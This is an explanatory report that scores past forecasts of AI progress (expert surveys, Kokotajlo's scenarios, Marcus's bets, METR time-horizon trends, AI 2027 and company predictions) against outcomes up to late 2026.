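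The latest survey results appeared in September 2026, more than 18 months after researchers answered. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the conferences that AI Impacts samples from.

Nobody can yet score the forecasts of high-level machine intelligence, but the surveys also covered specific tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey, noted that experts expected AI to achieve many of these tasks within ten years, so the outcomes would show how reliable their forecasts were. The table compares four task forecasts from 2016 and two from 2023 with what happened. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the two later forecasts.

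| Task (year of survey) | 50% chance by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Write simple algorithms in Python (2016) | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex wrote many such functions in 2021 |
| Write a good high-school history essay (2016) | 2026 | GPT-4 did so in 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest (2016) | 2050 | DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on a past paper in 2025, when the top student had scored 90 |
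| Routinely choose and prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals (2016) | 2059 | Partly achieved in 2026, but people still posed most of the problems |
| Build a payment-processing website from scratch (2023) | 2028 or earlier | Probably achieved by 2026, though no standard test exists |
| Download and fine-tune a language model without help (2023) | 2028 or earlier | Probably achieved by 2026, though not reliably |

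The first two tasks took 60–70% of the time that researchers had expected, while the Putnam took about a quarter. Researchers predicted the next steps in language and programming fairly well but greatly overestimated how long advanced mathematics would take. The Putnam result is slightly uncertain because the solutions were public before the model came out.

In robotics, by contrast, the median researcher in 2016 expected machines to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, but they could not. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper, found in 2023 that the 2016 survey had been reasonably well calibrated overall. Games and robotics had advanced more slowly than researchers expected, and language and programming had advanced faster. The 2022 survey was less accurate, because researchers expected some tasks to take years that ChatGPT and GPT-4 could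 do within months.

### Kokotajlo's story and Marcus's list

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, the same month as the Hypermind forecasts. It describes the next five years as a story, without probabilities, so a Brier score isn't possible. Its main predictions can still be compared with events:

| Year in the story | Prediction | What happened | Grade |
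|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Chatbots become popular, but critics find them shallow | ChatGPT came out in November 2022 | Right |
| 2023 | Training the largest models costs hundreds of millions of dollars, amid intense hype | OpenAI's chief executive put GPT-4's cost at over $100 million | Mostly right |
| 2023 | Self-driving cars still seem far off | Waymo won permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco | Wrong |
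| 2024 | Companies train nothing much larger, and the hype fades | Companies did refine existing models, but investment and public interest kept growing | Mostly wrong |
| 2025 | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts | Meta's Cicero reached the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022 | Right, but too late |
| 2025 | Developers make models work longer before answering, instead of making them bigger | OpenAI released o1 in 2024, though companies also kept building larger systems | Mostly right |
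| 2026 | AI assistants do serious economic work | Agents do much of the coding at AI companies, under supervision | Mostly right |
| 2026 | Propaganda and censorship by AI split the internet into separate political regions | No such split has occurred on the scale he described | Wrong |

Kokotajlo foresaw the general course of events very well, including the move towards models computing for longer before they answer, which Hypermind's numerical forecasts couldn't capture. He made errors in both directions. He expected AI to succeed at Diplomacy three years later than it did, and he was too pessimistic about self-driving cars and investment. The grades depend partly on how generously the grader reads his story, since phrases such as "serious economic work" can describe many outcomes.

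Gary Marcus made the opposite kind of forecast in May 2022. He listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029 and offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000. Marcus would lose if AI could do at least three:

| Task | Evidence by late 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Watch a film and explain the characters' conflicts and motives | Models score about 90% on questions about videos of up to an hour, but with subtitles | Undecided |
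| Read a novel and reliably answer questions about plot and motives | Models can take in a whole novel, but famous books may be in their training data | Undecided, probably close |
| Work as a competent cook in any kitchen | No robot is known to have done this | Not achieved |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or with a non-expert | Claude rebuilt a program of 16,000 lines, but by copying the behaviour of an existing one | Not achieved as worded |
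| Convert any proof in the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check | Models have written very long proofs in Lean, but OpenAI's Navier–Stokes code did not match its paper | Nearly achieved |

On a strict reading, AI has not yet done any of the five tasks, but Marcus's position is weaker than this suggests. His wording is very demanding. Few human programmers reliably write 10,000 lines without a bug, and few mathematicians could formalise an arbitrary proof from another field. Converting proofs seemed far off in 2022, and models can now do much of it. His prediction about the cook is the safest, and it depends on robotics, where researchers had also been too optimistic in 2016. AI has until 2029 to complete two more tasks besides the proofs.

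### Why forecasters underestimated progress

XPT participants badly underestimated spending on AI training runs. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports median forecasts of $35 million from superforecasters and $60 million from experts for the largest run by the end of 2024. Some participants argued that costs had been stuck near $10 million for years, that technology companies were cutting budgets, and that developers were running short of training text. Both groups expected $100 million to $180 million in 2030, according to Planned Obsolescence. Stanford University's AI Index later estimated the computing cost of training Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023, at $191 million.

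Hadshar put the participants' forecasts into a model from Epoch AI that estimates when AI will transform the economy. The median date was 2036 with Epoch's own inputs, 2052 with the experts' and 2065 with the superforecasters'. The growth of spending accounted for more of the difference than any other input. Growth compounds, so spending increases 2.4-fold in a decade at 9% a year, but 110-fold at 60% a year.

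Spending can't explain the first big miss on MATH, however. Google built Minerva from PaLM, and one XPT team put PaLM's training cost in the same range as that of earlier systems. Most of the improvement came from new methods. Minerva was trained on a large collection of mathematical text, wrote out its reasoning step by step, and generated many answers to each problem, then chose the most common one. Researchers published the last two techniques only in 2022, after the forecasters had submitted their numbers.

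New methods also explain much of the progress that followed. Steinhardt roughly estimated that training on worked reasoning added about 8 points to MATH scores in the next year, larger and better-trained models added about 11, and having less mathematical text took away about 1, for a net gain of 18. The Olympiad gold came after developers had begun to use reinforcement learning for reasoning. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had warned in 2021 that, if trends continued, progress would need better algorithms and not just larger models. Better algorithms did prove necessary, and they arrived within about 18 months.

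The Hypermind forecasters were wrong mainly about how fast scores on MATH would rise. Benchmark scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly near the top. When a model improves steadily along such a curve, the odds of a correct answer grow by a constant factor each year. The forecasts, from 6.9% in 2021 to 52% in 2025, already followed an S-shaped path, with the odds roughly doubling every year. The actual odds rose about fivefold a year up to January 2025. A forecaster who had known that average rate in advance would still have predicted only about 24% for June 2022, less than half of Minerva's actual score. Minerva's jump was sudden even compared with progress in the years that followed.

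Loose resolution criteria matter less for these large errors, but they can decide close cases. The official MATH score for June 2023 was 69.6%. The same system scored about 10 points higher when a second model selected the best answer, but the forecasting contest's rules excluded that score because the second model had trained on disallowed material. Within weeks of the deadline, GPT-4 reached 84.3% by running its own code. In the comments on *AI forecasting two years in*, some readers wanted to count such results, while others objected that math contestants may not use calculators. A program can solve some math contest problems by trying every possible answer. A difference of 15 points would have changed the verdict on Steinhardt's 2023 forecast, but not on the 2021 forecast of 21%.

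The choice of questions probably exaggerates how much forecasters underestimated AI progress in general. Organisers pick benchmarks that matter to AI developers and on which models still score badly, and developers then concentrate on the same benchmarks. MATH was one such benchmark. Robust image recognition attracted far less commercial effort, and progress on it was slower than forecast, as it was on many of the robot and game tasks in the 2016 forecasts. But the choice of questions can't explain why people who knew they were forecasting MATH predicted such low scores. The new reasoning methods and the growth in spending explain that better.

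## Forecasts made since 2024, and their outcomes so far

Some prominent forecasters thought AI might advance very quickly in 2025. It advanced more slowly, and several of them moved their predictions to later dates. In 2026, the best models improved faster than many of these forecasters had predicted. By November, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, the best known of these forecasts, expected AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027.

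### Extending the time-horizon trend

The simplest forecast assumes that an existing trend will continue. If a time horizon of h₀ doubles every d days, then after t days it will be

h = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, and in January METR (2026) estimated its 50% horizon at 320 minutes. The forecast from there depends heavily on the doubling time. The table uses a doubling time of 207 days, which is close to METR's seven-month rate for 2019 to 2025, and two shorter-period estimates that METR published in January, one for models since 2023 and one for models since 2024.

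| Doubling time | Forecast for 3 September 2026 | Forecast for 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 14 hours | 18 hours |
| 131 days | 24 hours | 37 hours |
| 89 days | 48 hours | 92 hours |

Faisal reports that METR, in its November 2026 update, found that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, so the fair comparison is with the middle column. The 40-hour result is close to the fastest forecast and implies a doubling time of 97 days.

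METR used different sets of tasks for the two models, so the 97-day doubling time is a rough figure. If Astra's horizon on the January suite were 20 hours, the doubling time would be 148 days, and if it were 80 hours, 72 days. But the seven-month trend would be right only if the November figure were almost three times too high.

The formula also assumes exponential growth. Using models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity by a fixed date. METR also rejected an S-shaped curve because growth showed no sign of slowing and the early part of such a curve gives little indication of where it will level off. A forecast that starts from 320 minutes at least avoids the range below half an hour, where Fithian found that growth looks too impressive.

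### Ajeya Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published her forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. The long-run trend implied a 50% horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by December, but she raised her median to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster than that trend. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40.

The following month, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at roughly 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra wrote that her forecast already seemed much too conservative. She was more impressed by the results on individual tasks than by the 12-hour estimate, which had too wide an interval to take literally. Of the suite's 19 software tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably. With ten months left,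 she thought agents' horizons would probably exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure them.

Astra's 40-hour horizon equals the 80th percentile of her January forecast and is less than half her February guess. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months after Astra's release, it would reach about 85 hours by the end of December. Her January forecast was therefore too low, and her February guess looks somewhat too high. The February guess may have been closer than this suggests, because she was forecasting for tasks like METR's existing ones, and the new suite includes some more open-ended ones.

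Cotra's forecast was so high because she thought long projects are easier to divide than short ones. Two programmers can't usefully share the fixing of one small bug, since each step depends on the last, but a month-long project usually splits into parts that different people can build at the same time. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could act as managers and divide much larger projects among the others. The time horizon, which is measured in hours of one person working alone, might then grow faster than exponentially.

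She doubted this would work completely. Splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole could itself be a two-month task. Agents did divide up the translation of Bun into Rust, but the old program already specified the result.

In January Cotra had also given a 10% chance that AI would carry out all AI research and development without human help by the end of 2026. This will almost certainly not happen. Her Brier penalty would then be 0.01, although one unlikely event not occurring is weak evidence about whether 10% was the right probability.

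### What *AI 2027* predicted

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario from the nonprofit AI Futures Project. In it, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027, speeds up AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Unlike Kokotajlo's 2021 story, it came with numerical predictions that others could check.

One forecast was that the best coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025. In August 2025, a commenter in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, noted that the best score had risen from about 64% when the scenario appeared to 75%. That was about half the predicted increase. The target was also harder to reach than it appeared, because faulty tasks in the benchmark limited a legitimate score to about 84%.

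The scenario's graph predicted a time horizon of four hours at 80% success by the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes in August, which another commenter in the same discussion considered strong evidence against the graph. At the end of the year, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 27 minutes, about a ninth of the predicted value. But Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, only a few months late, according to the METR chart that Naam reproduces, though this result was on METR's revised suite.

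The AI Futures Project graded its own numerical predictions for 2025 and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Its later grading raised the figure to 70–90%. In the project's scenario, a superhuman programmer arrives 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would happen around March 2028. At 80%, the midpoint of the later range, it would happen around September 2027. These are self-assessments, but the 2025 grade was unflattering and its main inputs were public.

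Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research who took short timelines seriously, had seen reasonably compelling arguments that 50% time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, acknowledged that they had not. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, and horizons had been doubling every 135 days that year, compared with a historical average of about 210 days. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months after the August date.

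### How its authors have changed their forecasts

Kokotajlo's own dates moved back during 2025 and then forward again:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| About January 2026 | Automated coder | 50% by late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | 50% by mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 |

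A leading AI company reaches the automated coder milestone when it would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The superhuman AI researcher is a more demanding milestone, reached when a company would rather rely on AI alone for research than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave several reasons for the change in April. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder needed, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

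A simplified calculation shows how much each change matters. An agent that starts with an 80% horizon of one hour needs about 11 doublings to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. That takes 60 months at the slower rate and 44 at the faster one, a difference of 16 months. Lowering the requirement from three years to one removes only 1.6 doublings, or about six months. The group's actual model also lets growth speed up, so its dates are earlier.

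By August the group was less willing to rely on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that nobody knows which horizon would allow a company to replace its programmers, or whether any finite one would. They preferred to extrapolate the multiplier by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. They subtracted 1 from this multiplier, since 1 means no effect, and assumed the remainder doubles at regular intervals. Engineers who work 1.5 times as fast would work twice as fast after one doubling and three times as fast after two.

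### The November update

METR's investigation of Anthropic changed the forecasts much more. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled and that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. From these estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Two natural ways of dividing the credit both give roughly this answer. If the contributions add, Anthropic would have moved at 1.2 times its old speed without AI, so the ratio is 2/1.2, or 1.67. If they multiply, the ratio is 2^0.8, or 1.74.

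*AI 2027* had forecast this much acceleration for five months later. In August, a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November had less than a 4% chance in the group's model, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings. All the forecasters in the group now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if companies don't deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

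They reached these dates by several routes:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far it has automated its research | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each extra ECI point | July or December 2027 |
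| Keep only the runs of the August model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker support than it appears, because most of them depend on the same small body of evidence from Anthropic. The last method also keeps only the runs that the group had considered very unlikely three months earlier. A mismatch this large between model and observation could mean that either one is wrong.

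How much a forecaster should change her mind because of METR's estimate depends on how reliable it is. Suppose she initially gave a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7, and that an investigation like METR's would report one 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, she should raise her 4% to 0.032/(0.032 + 0.096), or 25%. With a false-alarm rate of only 2%, she should raise it to 63%. METR gave a wide range for the acceleration, and Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to judge how likely a false alarm is. It is reasonable to change one's opinion a lot on this evidence, but not to become nearly certain about 2027. Lifland and colleagues call their analysis of why the model failed highly preliminary.

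Other forecasters also moved towards earlier dates. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz was unsurprised, because Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and he worries that some people are overreacting.

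Paul Christiano, who had bet against Yudkowsky that progress would be gradual and now sits on OpenAI's board, made the most extreme forecast, saying there was "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of an overthrow of the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls this an outlier even among people who worry about such risks, most of whom think the risks are more likely a few years away. Nobody will be able to score the forecast unless he has also given a numerical probability.

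### Surveys and forecasting sites

AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked several hundred people at the start of 2025 to predict the year's results. Their median forecasts of benchmark scores were fairly accurate, though slightly too high on the whole. However, the leading AI companies' revenue was nearly twice the median forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, started a panel in 2025 that repeatedly surveys experts on AI. The panel's median expert gave about a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Claude's part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appears to meet this condition 14 years early, though the Clay Institute has not decided on the prize. In 2022, experts had also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

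In 2020, forecasters on Metaculus expected the first general AI system in about 50 years. By the start of 2025 their median date was around 2031, but a year later it was around 2033. The date moved later even though AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, partly because some people had expected even more from that year. The question also requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car, so the date depends on robotics as well as on language models.

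### Company predictions that have come due

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. That October he said AI was already writing 90% of the code at Anthropic and at some of its customers. Greenblatt concluded that this was probably false even for Anthropic as a whole, if "code" had its ordinary meaning. Anthropic's later report that Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code in May 2026 supports his conclusion. May 2026 was eight months after the deadline for 90% and two months after the deadline for essentially all code.

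Amodei's forecast was therefore wrong about the software industry and too early even for Anthropic. But it was much closer than a forecast that AI's share of code would stay small. At Anthropic, that share had been in the low single digits before February 2025.

In October 2025, OpenAI set goals of building an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026, it announced that it had met the first goal, based on its own measurements. It defined an intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction.

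OpenAI later reported a 35% success rate for unaided work on tasks of four to eight hours, which only partly supports the claim. The result doesn't contradict the claim, because a human intern also needs supervision. But it isn't evidence of success on tasks that last days, and no outside group has confirmed that the system meets OpenAI's definition.

Anthropic also told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work on their own for days or weeks. The forecast period hasn't ended, and the mathematical results of 2026 satisfy part of the description. Other parts look much further off, judging by Hong's office tasks.

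In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, predicted that companies would have AI that year that could work as a mid-level engineer. In July 2026 he said that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. Company leaders have an interest in making optimistic predictions, so his admission of slower progress is more credible. It is still one person's impression, and it depends as much on how fast he had expected agents to improve as on what they can do.

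### The Marcus–Brundage bet

At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI as its adviser on preparing for AGI. Brundage wins if, by the end of 2027, AI systems can do at least eight of ten tasks. Four are close to tasks on Marcus's 2022 list, such as writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The others are to

- write biographies without obvious invented facts;
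- write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases;
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours;
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize;
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar;
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

Brundage gives $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus gives $2,000 if Brundage wins. Brundage would need a more than 91% chance of winning to come out ahead on average, so he expressed strong confidence by accepting those terms.

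Marcus is in the better position with a year left. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the ten tasks, and no AI is known to have written a book or screenplay of the required quality with little or no human help. If AI fails both of those, it must complete all the others for Brundage to win, including writing bug-free code and making a Nobel-class discovery. The Riemann proof might persuade some judges that AI has made such a discovery, but a mathematician chose the approach. Marcus could win even if AI completes seven of the ten tasks, which would be extraordinary progress.

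### Why progress can be both faster and slower than expected

Whether Astra exceeded expectations depends on which forecast it is compared with. Its horizon of about 40 hours is nearly three times what the seven-month trend predicted for its release date. But *AI 2027* projected agents that could do months of work at 80% success by late 2026. Astra's 80% horizon is probably between four and eight hours, less than a twentieth of a single working month (about 167 hours).

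The same forecast can also look too fast or too slow depending on the measure. Progress is far behind *AI 2027* on the length of tasks AI can complete, but the AI Futures Project now thinks it is five months ahead of the scenario on how much AI speeds up AI research. If METR's estimate of that speedup is right, agents with short horizons are more useful than the scenario assumed, perhaps because researchers supervise them and correct their mistakes. If the estimate is too high, progress may be behind the scenario on both measures.

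The apparent pace of progress depends just as much on the required success rate. Between o3 in April 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 that November, the 50% horizon tripled from 94 to 289 minutes, doubling every 137 days. Over the same seven months, the 80% horizon rose only from 20 to 27 minutes, a pace that would double it in about 17 months. A few months later, Mythos Preview reached an 80% horizon of four hours.

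The right success rate depends on how people will use the system. A reader commenting on Marcus points out that 50% may already be transformative for a developer who reviews an agent's work, because she can keep the good half and discard the rest. A business that sends the output straight to customers may need between 95% and 99.9%. By late 2026, the developer could reasonably say that a forecast from 2025 had come true, while the business was still waiting for the same forecast to do so.
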